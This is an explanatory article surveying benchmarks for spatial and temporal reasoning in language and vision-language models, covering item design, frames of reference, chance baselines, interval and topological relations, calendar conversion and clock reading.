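# Benchmarks for spatial and temporal reasoning in language and vision-language models: what they measure and what they miss

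## What is a spatial or temporal reasoning benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. In a spatial or temporal reasoning benchmark, the questions are about where things are, how far apart they are, how they move, when events happen and in what order. Some are short puzzles about who is in which room. Others require the model to estimate the position of a moving object from a table of distance readings.

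A language model takes text and produces text. Developers train it on very large amounts of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and it writes its answers by predicting one token after another. A vision-language model, or VLM, also takes images or video. *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design in which a vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns them into a sequence of vectors of numbers, which the language model processes together with the words of the question. Many papers call such a system a multimodal large language model. A reasoning model is a language model or VLM trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, was an early example.

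Much of the interest in these tests comes from robotics, driving and navigation. A robot that fetches a mug has to judge where the mug is and whether its arm will clear the bottle next to it. A self-driving car has to track the positions and paths of other vehicles and pedestrians, and a warehouse delivery robot has to turn a described route into movement. *Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Mallahnezhad, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2026) calls spatial understanding a bottleneck on putting VLMs into robots. As some evidence for this, the survey reports that models trained with depth images did about twice as well in a pick-and-place experiment as models that received only color images. A benchmark score alone does not establish how a robot will behave, however, because answering a question about a cup does not test whether the robot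 can pick it up.

### What an item contains

An item is a single question in a benchmark, together with its input and reference answer. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) presented bAbI, a set of 20 simple text tasks. In one bAbI item, the input is a few sentences that place a triangle to the right of a blue square and a red square on top of the blue one. The question is whether the red square is to the left of the triangle. The reference answer is "yes", and responses are scored as right or wrong.

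Benchmark builders obtain the answer key, the full set of reference answers, in different ways. Weston and colleagues simulated a small world, much like a text adventure game, so the program that wrote the story also held the true state of every object. Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues (2019), in *"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"*, had no such record for their temporal benchmark, MCTACO, because its questions are about what is usual in everyday life. They asked four crowd workers to judge each candidate answer and kept only the answers on which all four agreed. Other builders compute the key from 3D scans of real rooms.

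The table gives one short item for each main kind of question.

| Group | Kind | Example item | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Relation | Is the cup to the left of the plate? | Yes |
| Spatial | Direction | Where is the lime relative to the lemon? | Below |
| Spatial | Distance | How far is the table from the wall? | 1.5 m |
| Spatial | Size | Which is larger, the banana or the lime? | The banana |
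| Spatial | Route | The kitchen is north of the hallway and the den is east of it. How do you get from the den to the kitchen? | West, then north |
| Spatial | Viewpoint | If I sit on the sofa, what is on my right? | The lamp |
| Temporal | Order | Julie was at school yesterday and went to the park this afternoon. Where was she before the park? | School |
| Temporal | Duration | A company chairman commented on a deal. How long did he speak? | 30 minutes or an hour, but not nine hours |
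| Temporal | Date | What is the date ten days after 25 March 2026? | 4 April 2026 |
| Temporal | Frequency | Which do most people do more often, go for a walk or go on vacation? | Go for a walk |
| Spatiotemporal | Motion | Does the car in the video move towards the camera or away from it? | Away |
| Spatiotemporal | Speed | A cyclist covers the 50 metres between two markers in 10 seconds. How fast is she going? | 5 m/s |
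| Spatiotemporal | Tracking | Four sensors report their distance from a moving object at each time step. Where is it each time? | A list of x, y positions |

The route and order items are shortened versions of two bAbI items, and the duration item comes from MCTACO. *Benchmarking Spatiotemporal Reasoning in LLMs and Reasoning Models* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents STARK, a sensor benchmark whose tasks include tracking, which means estimating a changing position from measurements over time.

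Among the temporal rows, the date item requires only calculation, while the duration item depends on a sense of how long such things take. Researchers often divide temporal reasoning along roughly these lines, into temporal arithmetic and temporal semantics (the meaning of "before", "after" and "because"). Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tested that division in *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* and found little support for it in the benchmarks they examined. They were concerned with construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. An item labelled "temporal reasoning" may depend mostly on arithmetic, reading comprehension or remembered facts.

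### Four design choices

A benchmark has to specify what the model receives, what it must work out, how it must answer and whether it may use tools. Changing any of these can change what the same question tests.

How a model works out the distance from a chair to a door depends on the input. If the input is a pair of coordinates in metres, with the chair at (1, 2) and the door at (4, 6), the model can use the Pythagorean theorem to get √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres. If the input is a photograph, the model has to judge scale from objects of familiar size, such as the door. If the input is a video in which the chair and the door never appear together, the model first has to work out the room's layout from separate frames.

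The inputs are usually text, coordinates, a single image, several views of one scene, video or sensor readings. Text-only versions require no visual perception, so they help to show whether a VLM fails at perception or at reasoning, as Mallahnezhad and colleagues note. Adding input can lower accuracy. When researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a depth image as well as the photograph, its accuracy on object positions fell from 70.6% to 61.8%. The survey's explanation is that depth helps only a model that has learned to use it.

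Benchmark questions differ in the kind of reasoning they require and the number of steps it takes. Liu and colleagues separate qualitative questions ("is it behind?") from quantitative ones ("how many metres?"), and questions about static scenes from dynamic ones, where the model has to imagine a change such as a rotation or a new viewpoint. They also grade questions by how much inference they require. At the lowest level, the model can read the answer off the scene. At higher levels, it has to combine facts. For example, if A is below B, and B is to the left of C, then C is above and to the right of A. The highest level includes problems such as folding a flat pattern into a cube or predicting the order in which a stack of blocks will fall.

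The answer mode is the form the answer must take, such as a choice from a list of options, a yes or no, a number, an ordered list or a program. *Multimodal Spatial Reasoning in the Large Model Era* (Zheng, Dongfang and colleagues, 2025) also includes geometric outputs, such as a box around an object or a trajectory, and actions for a robot to carry out. When a benchmark lists options, a model can guess among them or eliminate some. Asking for a number without options removes that help, but the benchmark then needs a rule for scoring near misses, and different rules can give quite different scores.

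Access to tools also changes what a benchmark measures. Quan and colleagues tested each model both answering directly and writing Python code for an interpreter to run. Existing software can easily answer many geometric questions. For example, Quan and colleagues built no special comparison method for their items on whether one shape overlaps or contains another, because standard spatial libraries already answer them all correctly. A model with the interpreter therefore has to recognize the right method and code it correctly, while a model without it has to work through the geometry in words. Both abilities are worth measuring, but scores from the two settings are not comparable.

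### Whose left?

Spatial words often depend on a point of view. A person facing a door in the north wall of a room, with a window in the east wall, can say that the door is in front of her and the window is on her right. This description is egocentric, meaning that it is relative to the observer. If she turns around, the door is behind her and the window is on her left. An allocentric description uses a fixed frame independent of the observer. The door is in the north wall and the window is in the east wall, whichever way she faces.

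In this simple case, her heading is enough to convert one into the other. The window lies at 90°, measured clockwise from north, and subtracting her heading gives its direction relative to her. When she faces the door, that is 90° − 0° = 90°, to her right. After she turns, it is 90° − 180° = −90°, to her left. If she also walks about the room, the calculation depends on her position too. A model given a video filmed by a moving person has to make this kind of conversion repeatedly, usually without being given the heading.

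Papers use "allocentric" in different ways. *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) applies it to the viewpoint of another person in the scene. For example, a bag that is to the left of a man from the camera's viewpoint can be to his right from his own. Mallahnezhad and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by separating world-centric frames, which are fixed to the surroundings, from object-centric frames, which are defined relative to an object in the scene.

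The difference matters for marking, because an item that leaves its frame unstated can have two correct answers. *AlloEgo-VLM* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to find the plant to the right of a sofa that faces the observer. The sofa's right is the observer's left, so if there is a plant on each side, a robot that assumes the wrong frame goes to the wrong plant. Some benchmark builders avoid this ambiguity by defining the frame themselves. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), which uses computer-rendered scenes, defines "behind" as further along the camera's line of sight, projected onto the ground, and defines "left", "right" and "in front" in the same way. This makes the answer key unambiguous, but CLEVR does not test whether a model can take any other point of view.

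### Baselines

A score of 60% can be good or poor, depending on how well random guessing would do. Guessing gets 50% on yes/no items with equal numbers of each answer, and 25% on items with four options. A simple correction divides the gain over chance by the largest gain possible, (score − chance) / (1 − chance). With this correction, a score of 60% becomes 0.20 on the yes/no items and 0.47 on the four-option items.

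Random guessing is often too low a baseline because some answers are more common than others. If 70% of the items in a set have the answer "yes", a program that always says "yes" scores 70%. This is the most-frequent-answer baseline. Zhou and colleagues published several strategies that ignore the question next to their real results, and their figures show that the best such strategy can depend on the scoring rule. Systems had to mark each candidate answer as likely or unlikely. Under the strict rule, which counted a question only if every mark was right, random marking scored 8.1%, always "likely" 12.1% and always "unlikely" 17.4%. Under a more lenient measure with partial credit, always "likely" rose to 49.8%, while always "unlikely" stayed at 17.4%.

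Johnson and colleagues designed CLEVR so that such strategies would not help. Its objects come in two sizes, eight colors, two materials and three shapes. On questions about these attributes, a system that received the question but no image scored close to 50%, 12.5%, 50% and 33.3%, the rates expected from random guessing. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching. Later benchmarks still need baselines. In *Thinking in Space*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that 7 of the 12 open-source models they tested scored below chance level on VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of indoor spaces.

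A human baseline marks the other end of the scale, but how much it tells us depends on how researchers collected it. The human score on MCTACO under the strict rule was 75.8%, against 42.7% for a system built on the language model BERT, and it came from one expert who answered 100 questions. The answer key records what several people agreed on, so any one person will sometimes disagree with it, and a system could score above 75.8%. For CLEVR, Johnson and colleagues took the majority vote of three workers on each of 5,500 questions, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes, so the two benchmarks measure "human performance" differently. For sensor problems that few people could solve in their heads, Quan and colleagues compared models with standard estimation algorithms instead.

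### From block worlds to sensors

Asking a machine questions about a small artificial world goes back at least to SHRDLU, a 1972 program that handled simulated blocks. bAbI continued this approach in 2015 with questions about colored shapes. CLEVR applied it to pictures a year later, with 100,000 rendered images and nearly a million generated questions, and in 2019 MCTACO added crowd-written questions about time in everyday life. From 2024, the inputs became closer to what a machine would encounter in the real world. *STBench* (2024) tested language models on more than 60,000 question-answer pairs about spatio-temporal analysis, VSI-Bench used video of real rooms, and STARK used simulated sensor readings in 2025. In *SpatialWorld* (2026), the model sees a 3D environment from its own position, chooses an action, and then works from the resulting view, rather than from a fixed image or recording.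 *More Than Seeing* (October 2026) still includes 627 of bAbI's yes/no position questions in its text-only evaluation of spatial reasoning.

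## How is spatial reasoning tested in text alone?

A text benchmark replaces the scene with sentences, coordinates or a grid of characters.

### Chains of relations

Suppose a story places A to the left of B and B above C, and the question is where A is relative to C. If C is at (0, 0), then B is one step above it at (0, 1), and A is one step to the left of B at (−1, 1), so A is above and to the left of C. Papers usually call each stated relation a "hop", so this question takes two hops. Adding "C is to the right of D" puts D at (−1, 0). A is then directly above D, and working that out takes all three hops.

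The position items in bAbI need only one or two links. More seriously, Shi, Zhang and Lipani (2022) found in *StepGame* that 23.2% of the position task's test items also appeared in its training data. For the route task, the overlap in the relevant sentences and questions was 80.2%. A system could therefore score well by remembering answers.

Shi and colleagues built StepGame from chains of letters joined by up to ten links. Their program picks the letters, draws a random direction for each link, and turns each link into a sentence using templates written by crowd workers. It then shuffles the sentences and adds a question about where one letter is relative to another. The nine possible answers are eight directions and "overlap", so random guessing scores about 11%.

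The program can also add facts that do not change the answer. Some form a separate chain about other letters, and some branch off the main chain without rejoining it. Others give a second route between letters already in the chain. A solver has to work out which sentences matter before combining them.

The table gives accuracy at three chain lengths. The rows use different sets of items, so they are only roughly comparable.

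| System | Source | 1 link | 5 links | 10 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specially trained network, with irrelevant facts | Shi and colleagues | 85.8% | 31.3% | 21.5% |
| GPT-4, corrected items | Li and colleagues | 100% | 40% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1, text only | Rajpal and colleagues | 99% | 79% | 58% |
| GPT-5.1, given a grid | Rajpal and colleagues | 92% | 86% | 84% |
| Logic program, no language model | Li and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% |

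The network in the first row scored 99.9% on the two bAbI tasks, so StepGame is harder. But part of the decline in 2022 came from mistakes in the benchmark. In *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024) checked 214 sentence templates and found 14 wrong, including several that reversed left and right. Longer stories use more templates, so they were more likely to include a faulty one. Among items without irrelevant facts, 8% of the one-link stories and 54% of the ten-link stories had at least one faulty sentence.

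On the corrected items, Li and colleagues matched each sentence to its template and passed the result to a logic program, which added up the steps and made no mistakes. GPT-4 did much worse on long chains, although it was tested on only 20 items per length. When the researchers had it find the chain first and then calculate coordinates, its accuracy at ten links rose from 25% to 95%. *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (2024) also reports that GPT-4 did very well when it was given a ready-made chain. Much of the difficulty seems to be finding the right sentences and putting them in order.

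The coordinate prompts may also have improved results because they include StepGame's rule that every link is one step of equal length. Ordinary English has no such rule. In the example above, A is directly above D only if "left of B" and "right of D" mean the same distance. The basic instructions that Li and colleagues print do not mention the rule, so a model has to infer it from worked examples.

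The same caution applies to the grid in the table. In *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2026), a model extracted the relations from a story, a Python program placed the letters on a grid, and the model answered from the grid. GPT-5.1's average over all ten lengths rose from 74.3% to 88.1%. The grid fixes the spacing between letters and also keeps track of their positions, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

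*DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) extended the chains to 100 links. Its path never visits the same position twice, so no loop can make a long chain easier than it looks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled longer chains than the other models, but their accuracy dropped markedly at 50 links and approached the guessing rate at 100. Some of the failures on long chains were refusals, since the reasoning models tended to decline to answer while the other models guessed.

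### Containing, touching and overlapping

Directions leave out relations such as "the lake is in the park" or "France touches Spain". These are topological relations, which stay the same if someone stretches the map without tearing it.

The standard formal vocabulary for topological relations between shapes is the nine-intersection model, which Max Egenhofer and colleagues developed for geographic databases around 1990. It divides each shape into an interior, a boundary and an exterior, and records whether each part of one shape shares any points with each part of the other. For a lake that lies inside a park without reaching its edge, the nine results are as follows.

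| | Lake interior | Lake boundary | Lake exterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park interior | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Park boundary | No | No | Yes |
| Park exterior | No | No | Yes |

This pattern means "contains". If the lake reaches the edge of the park, the middle cell changes to "yes" and the relation becomes "covers". Two regions touch if their boundaries meet but their interiors do not. They overlap if their interiors meet and each region extends outside the other. Nine yes-or-no results allow 512 patterns, but two simple regions without holes can produce only eight: disjoint, touches, overlaps, equals, contains, inside, covers and covered by.

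Geometry software stores each shape as a list of corner coordinates. It calculates where the edges cross, fills in the nine cells and looks up the name of the pattern, so a benchmark builder can generate thousands of pairs of shapes and get the answers automatically. The main risk is that a tiny rounding error can turn "touches" into "overlaps" or "disjoint" when two shapes share an edge. As with STARK, a model that can call the same software has to do little of the geometry itself.

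*SpartQA* (Mirzaee, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues, 2021) uses a grammar and a set of reasoning rules to generate scene descriptions with questions and answers. These items mix topological relations with directions and distances. For example, if a circle is inside box A and box A is to the left of box B, the circle is to the left of box B. Most of the benchmark is synthetic, but people wrote a smaller part.

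SpaRTUN, a later benchmark of the same kind, includes items that ask for every relation between two objects and counts an incomplete list as wrong. Rajpal and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored 63.7% on these items from the text and 60.2% from a grid, so the grid did not help as it had on StepGame. Models extracted the relations less accurately from SpaRTUN's descriptions, and those mistakes went into the grid.

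### Maps and trajectories

Other tests use real geography. In 2023 Peter Mooney and colleagues gave ChatGPT an exam in geographic information systems, the software used to store and analyze maps. A model can earn marks on such an exam by recalling course material as well as by reasoning about places.

*STBench* separates the two to some extent. Its 13 tasks fall into four groups: knowledge, reasoning, exact calculation and practical applications. The questions draw on business listings, city zones and recorded journeys, with positions given as latitude and longitude. Nearly all are multiple choice or yes/no.

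GPT-4o did well on questions that needed only one fact or one comparison. Given a pair of coordinates, it picked the right city from five in the same state 96.6% of the time, and it identified which region contained a point 91.9% of the time. But it scored 11.0% when asked which regions a path crossed and in what order, below the 20% expected from guessing randomly among the five options. An earlier ChatGPT model scored 92.4% on points and 2.6% on paths. Scores that far below chance suggest a systematic error or answers that did not name a valid option.

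On the calculation tasks, GPT-4o chose the correct one of eight compass directions between two places 54.3% of the time and correctly counted the meetings between two moving objects 34.0% of the time. It judged whether a journey had an artificial detour with 60.2% accuracy, where chance is about 50%. Many of the smaller models scored exactly 50% on that task, the score a model gets by always giving the same answer.

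These results understate what the models of 2024 could do. On every task except predicting the next point of a journey, the researchers cut off answers after 15 tokens, which left no room to work through the problem. When they added two examples with worked reasoning, ChatGPT's accuracy at telling cars, bikes and pedestrians apart rose from 44.8% to 61.0%. Two solved examples raised its score on compass directions from 17.0% to 43.2%.

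Extra training also improved Gemma-2B, a small open model, from 19.9% to 92.0% at naming the city, but only from 19.7% to 47.1% on directions. Training can teach a model which coordinates belong to which city, but each direction question needs a new calculation.

### Drawing and building

In newer benchmarks, the model has to produce something, such as a drawing. *LTD-Bench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) has 183 items, all in text. In the easiest drawing items, the model writes a letter as a grid of zeros and ones, such as a K in five rows and four columns. In harder ones, it writes Python code that draws a letter from curves, or an object such as a cat with pointed ears, and the evaluators run the code to produce the picture. In the recognition items, the model reads a grid or a piece of drawing code and names the character.

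DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had the highest average score, 71.5%. It beat GPT-4.1-mini on recognition, 73.6% to 47.2%, but GPT-4.1-mini was better at drawing, 77.5% to 72.9%. A Llama model retrained on DeepSeek-R1's output gained 18 percentage points on recognition and lost 3 on drawing. At least for these models, long written reasoning seems to help more with recognizing pictures than with drawing them.

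The grades for the drawings are less reliable. Human graders accepted 32% of the grid letters from Llama 3.3, while GPT-4.1, used as an automatic grader, accepted 60%. The two methods ranked the models similarly, but there were differences. On the grid letters, for example, the human graders ranked DeepSeek-R1 above GPT-4o, while GPT-4.1 ranked it below. Only GPT-4.1 graded the hardest drawings.

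*Spatial Competence Benchmark* (Vira and Harris, April 2026) avoids this problem by using programs to check the answers. It has 22 tasks and 285 items. The prompts are text, except that one task uses images for its largest grids. The answers are mostly structured lists of coordinates, edges or actions. In one task, the model has to place a crowd behind a building so that a sniper cannot see anyone, and the checker draws the sniper's view and counts the visible pixels. In another, the model has to reshape a landscape so that simulated rain collects in three lakes at different heights.

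The tasks form three groups: deduction from formal rules, construction, and planning a sequence of actions. The table gives accuracy without tools and, in brackets, the change in percentage points when models could use Python and web search.

| Model | Deduction (75 items) | Construction (171 items) | Planning (39 items) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% (−4.0) | 51.9% (+15.0) | 50.0% (−8.3) | 57.6% (+6.8) |
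| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81.3% (−6.7) | 51.4% (+12.3) | 39.0% (+23.6) | 57.6% (+8.8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.3% (+6.7) | 30.2% (+4.3) | 27.5% (−7.8) | 34.9% (+3.2) |

Scores fall from deduction to construction to planning for all three models, although GPT-5.2 drops only 1.9 points between construction and planning, and each model had one attempt per item. Scores also vary widely among the planning tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 100% on the rainfall task, while every model scored zero on flattening terrain with explosives, with or without tools.

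Tools helped most where existing software could already solve the task. One construction task is to join a set of points into triangles so that no point lies inside the circle through any triangle's corners. The models scored between 4% and 16% on this task without tools and between 40% and 64% with them, because a standard library function computes such triangulations. The gains on planning came from one model, Gemini, and mostly from one game. Since the models received Python and web search together, the results do not show how much each contributed.

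The limit on how much text a model could write mattered even more. On the deduction tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 4% with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 76% with a limit of 32,768. Doubling the limit to 65,536 did not improve the score.

Vira and Harris also had another model classify the failures. Of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures without tools, 68% were answers whose parts looked reasonable but did not fit together. For GPT-5.2, 68% were refusals or empty answers, so its low scores often reflect missing answers rather than geometric errors.

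### Spatial ability or symbol manipulation?

The logic program that solves StepGame only matches sentences and adds pairs of numbers, so a perfect score does not require anything like a mental picture of the scene. Liu and colleagues argue that language models learn "left of" as a statistical pattern in text, while people reason with mental models that preserve the geometry.

*LTD-Bench* counters that vision is not necessary for spatial reasoning, because people who have been blind from birth develop good spatial abilities through touch and spoken descriptions. On this view, a model trained only on text should also be able to develop spatial understanding.

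Evidence from people born blind shows that spatial reasoning does not require sight, but it does not show that text alone is enough. People born blind still experience distance and direction directly when they walk through rooms, reach for objects, and hear where sounds come from, which a text-only model never does.

Tests with unfamiliar wording are more informative. McPheat and colleagues replaced the direction words with invented ones and provided example stories in both the new wording and English. GPT-4o's accuracy on one-link items fell from 99% to 37%, while changing the names of the objects made little difference. The model had to work out the new vocabulary as well as the positions, so the test doesn't measure geometry alone. Still, the score of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 99% to 30% in ordinary Swedish, even though the layouts were no harder.

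Training a model on single-step spatial problems does not necessarily help it solve problems that chain several steps. In *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026), small models trained on one-step direction sentences scored 12.7% to 14.9% on StepGame, about the same as the 14.2% before training. Training on a table of how spatial relations combine raised the score to only 18.4%.

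Some evidence from a multimodal model suggests that text-only spatial reasoning may involve both representing the scene and applying symbolic rules. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares the effects of damaging the model's generation and understanding pathways. On one-link StepGame items, damaging the generation pathway lowered accuracy by 18.4 points, much more than damaging the understanding pathway did. At five links, damaging either pathway did similar harm. The paper's interpretation is that the generation pathway represents the scene, the understanding pathway applies the rules, and long chains need both. But the undamaged model scored only 32.4% at five links and 19.2% at nine, so the evidence is weakest for long chains.

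## Can models work out dates, durations and the order of events?

Some questions about time ask only which of two events came first. Others ask for the complete timeline of a story, a date in another calendar or the time on a clock face.

### Thirteen relations between two periods

The standard formal vocabulary for the order of events is Allen's interval algebra, which computer scientist James F. Allen introduced in 1983. It names each possible arrangement of two periods of time, based on how their starts and ends compare. The nine-intersection model does the equivalent for regions on a map.

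In Allen's interval algebra, a meeting from 9:00 to 10:30 "overlaps" a call from 10:00 to 11:00 because the meeting starts first, the call starts before the meeting ends, and the call ends last. The term is narrower than in ordinary English. If the call ran from 9:30 to 10:00, most people would still say the two overlapped, but in the algebra the meeting "contains" the call.

The table keeps the meeting at 9:00 to 10:30 and moves the call.

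| Time of the call | Meeting relative to call | Call relative to meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 to 11:30 | before | after |
| 10:30 to 11:00 | meets | met by |
| 10:00 to 11:00 | overlaps | overlapped by |
| 9:00 to 11:00 | starts | started by |
| 8:30 to 11:00 | during | contains |
| 8:30 to 10:30 | finishes | finished by |
| 9:00 to 10:30 | equals | equals |

That makes 13 relations, because "equals" is the same in both directions. No others are possible. The call's start and end can each fall before the meeting, at its start, within it, at its end or after it. They fall in different places in ten arrangements. In three more, both fall before, both within or both after the meeting.

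A solver can combine relations, but the result is not always a single relation. Suppose the meeting overlaps the call and the call overlaps lunch, so lunch starts during the call and ends after it. If the meeting ends at 10:30, it overlaps a lunch that starts at 10:15, meets one that starts at 10:30, and is before one that starts at 10:45. A solver given only the two "overlaps" relations has to keep all three possibilities.

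Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the 13 relations to test whether models can rebuild a whole timeline. They wrote 360 short narratives, most of them personal stories set in Bangladesh, and labeled the relation between every pair of events. The median narrative has 17 events. Few narratives give dates, so a model has to infer the timeline from the wording, including any jumps back in time. Five models had to return the full table of relations for each narrative.

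A program that always answers "before" would be right on 60.7% of the scored pairs, and no model was as accurate. The best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored 45.2%. Most of the gap came from badly formed tables, because the scoring program threw out a whole row if it had one symbol too many or too few, which happened often in long rows. Recovering the usable cells from those rows brought DeepSeek roughly level with the program that always answers "before".

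Because always answering "before" is so accurate, the researchers used macro-F1 as their main measure. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most cases of a relation and rarely names it when it doesn't apply. Macro-F1 averages F1 over all 13 relations, so rare relations count as much as common ones. Always answering "before" scores 0.058, and DeepSeek scored 0.270. No model scored above 0.07 on "overlaps" or "overlapped by", which together make up only 2.5% of the pairs. Models also did badly on flashbacks, where a story describes the later event first.

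A timeline can be free of contradictions and still be wrong. Sakhawat and colleagues removed the contradictions from each model's answers, altering the answers as little as possible, but accuracy on the pairs the model had answered barely changed.

### Facts, common sense and invented timelines

Questions in most text benchmarks cover a small part of a timeline. One large group of these questions is about facts that change over time. Suppose a passage says that an engineer worked at a shipyard from 2004 to 2009 and at a university from 2009 to 2016. To say where she worked in 2012, a model has to find the period that includes 2012. TimeQA, from 2021, contains questions like this, built from Wikipedia paragraphs and facts with start and end dates. TempReason, from 2023, tests relations between times and events, and comes with a set of plain date calculations.

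MenatQA, also from 2023, makes such questions harder by shuffling the passage, changing the period in the question, or adding a counterfactual condition, such as "if she had stayed at the shipyard until 2013".

A model may already know where a famous person worked and not need the dates in the passage. To reduce this problem, *Temporal Understanding Under Deictic Frame of Reference* (Zhang and Rayz, 2025) replaced the names and events in TimeQA passages with placeholders. It then moved the date of "now" along each timeline and asked four models to rate how close an event was to it, from 0 to 1. The meaning of "ten years ago" depends on when someone says it, just as an egocentric spatial description depends on where the speaker is. The ratings peaked at the present and fell as events became more distant, up to about 50 years away. Beyond that, two of the models sometimes rated distant events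 as close to the present. The ratings had no answer key, so they don't show how often the models were right.

TimeDial (2021) tests common sense about time in conversations, while MCTACO used short passages. The model picks from a list of options, and more than one can be right. For example, if a speaker has a train at five and it is half past four, "thirty minutes" and "half an hour" both fit a remark about the time left, but "three hours" does not.

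Broader suites test many of these abilities together. TRAM, from 2024, has multiple-choice questions on topics including order, duration, frequency, typical times, causes, arithmetic and the endings of stories. TimeBench, from the same year, combines ten benchmarks covering symbolic calculation, common sense and events. A model's average score on such a suite can hide large differences between tasks.

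Test of Time (2025) is a synthetic benchmark that more thoroughly prevents models from relying on remembered facts. Its semantic half uses invented facts about entities with labels instead of names, for example that E5 held role R2 from 1983 to 1991. The questions include which event came first, what was true in a given year, and how many events fell within a period. The prompts can run to several thousand tokens, so a model also has to find the relevant facts in a long list. The arithmetic half covers time addition, durations, schedules and time zones.

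Abbood and colleagues ran six small open models on TRAM and Test of Time before training them further. The models had 3 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), so the results do not represent the best models of 2026.

| Test | Lowest score | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAM, arithmetic | 25.7% | 70.1% | 87.7% |
| TRAM, semantic | 10.0% | 61.4% | 70.6% |
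| Test of Time, arithmetic | 15.4% | 50.2% | 72.1% |
| Test of Time, semantic | 27.9% | 42.5% | 55.9% |

Median scores are lower on Test of Time than on TRAM. The missing background knowledge could explain this, but so could the answer format, since TRAM is multiple choice and Test of Time requires the model to write its own answer in a set format.

### Converting calendars and solving date puzzles

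Even a two-step date calculation can be difficult if it involves an unfamiliar calendar. For example, finding the Hebrew date ten days after 13 September 2025 means adding ten days to get 23 September, then converting that to 1 Tishri 5786, the Jewish New Year. The conversion is the hard step because the Hebrew calendar follows both the moon and the sun and adds a thirteenth month in some years.

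*SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tests conversions between the Gregorian calendar and the Chinese lunar, Hebrew, Islamic, Persian and Shaka (Indian solar) calendars. Some questions require adding days or weeks to a date. Others require working out when a festival such as Christmas will fall in another calendar some years later. A program fills in question templates for any chosen starting date and calculates the answers, so researchers can keep producing questions that were not in any model's training data.

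The six main models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 34.5% over starting dates from 1960 to 2060. They did worse on future dates. They were better at converting from the Gregorian calendar than into it, by 4.0 to 17.5 percentage points. Miao and colleagues suggest this is because training text contains more conversions from Gregorian dates.

The yes/no questions are a weak part of SPAN. Each one contains the correct date, so the answer is always "yes". Because these questions make up half of the benchmark, a program that always said "yes" would score 50% overall and beat the models' average. The models scored about 19 points higher on yes/no questions than on open ones. Since there are equal numbers of each, their overall average implies scores of roughly 44% on yes/no questions and 25% on open ones. The models therefore rejected a correct date more than half the time.

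The reasoning model o1 averaged 59.29%. GPT-4o did much better, averaging 95.31%, when it could write Python code and call a date-conversion function. But the researchers had used the same function to calculate the answer key. GPT-4o still had to work out what to calculate and write working code, but it did not have to know how to convert between the calendars. Web search barely helped GPT-4o, which averaged 43.69% with it.

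In *Time Puzzles*, a benchmark from January 2026, a model has to find every date that fits a list of clues. For example, the date might be a Friday the 13th, in autumn, in the year of King Charles III's coronation. The coronation was in 2023, which had Friday the 13ths in January and October, so the answer is 13 October 2023. Without the autumn clue, the model would have to give both dates. The main score counts only complete answers with no wrong dates, so a date that is one day off earns no credit.

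Wang and Dong (2026), in *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*, made two versions of 600 puzzles, the original with clues such as historical events and a second with explicit dates in their place. Without tools, GPT-5 solved 55.3% of the originals and 84.7% of the explicit versions, while GPT-4.1 solved 35.2% and 63.0%. Using explicit dates removed about two thirds of GPT-5's failures, so most of its difficulty was with the facts behind the clues. In the remaining failures, about 15% of the puzzles, GPT-5 made mistakes in combining dates it already had.

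Web search improved scores on the original puzzles, but usually not to the level of the explicit ones. A code interpreter made GPT-5 slightly worse on the originals. On SPAN, code helped and search did not, but the two results are consistent. SPAN's hard step is a calculation that a function can do, while the hard step in the original puzzles is often finding out when something happened. Wang and Dong estimate human accuracy at 80%, but that figure comes from one of them attempting 30 puzzles with a web browser.

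### Reading clocks and calendars from images

When a question includes a picture of a clock, a model has to read the hands before it can reason about the time. At 2:35, the minute hand is at 210° clockwise from the 12 (35 × 6°) and the hour hand is at 77.5° (2 × 30° + 35 × 0.5°), slightly nearer to the 3 than to the 2. A model that picks the numeral nearest the hour hand reads the time as 3:35, which is an hour late.

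*How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* reports that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the labels on the dial, but much less accurately when the tip stops short. The hour hand is usually too short to reach the numerals, so a model has to judge where the hand would point if it were longer. Models have the same difficulty with compasses and pressure gauges.

*Lost in Time*, a 2025 benchmark by Saxena, Gema and Minervini, covers analog clocks and yearly calendars. Reading a calendar image is a different problem from reading a clock, because the model has to find the right cell in a grid of small numbers and may then have to count from it.

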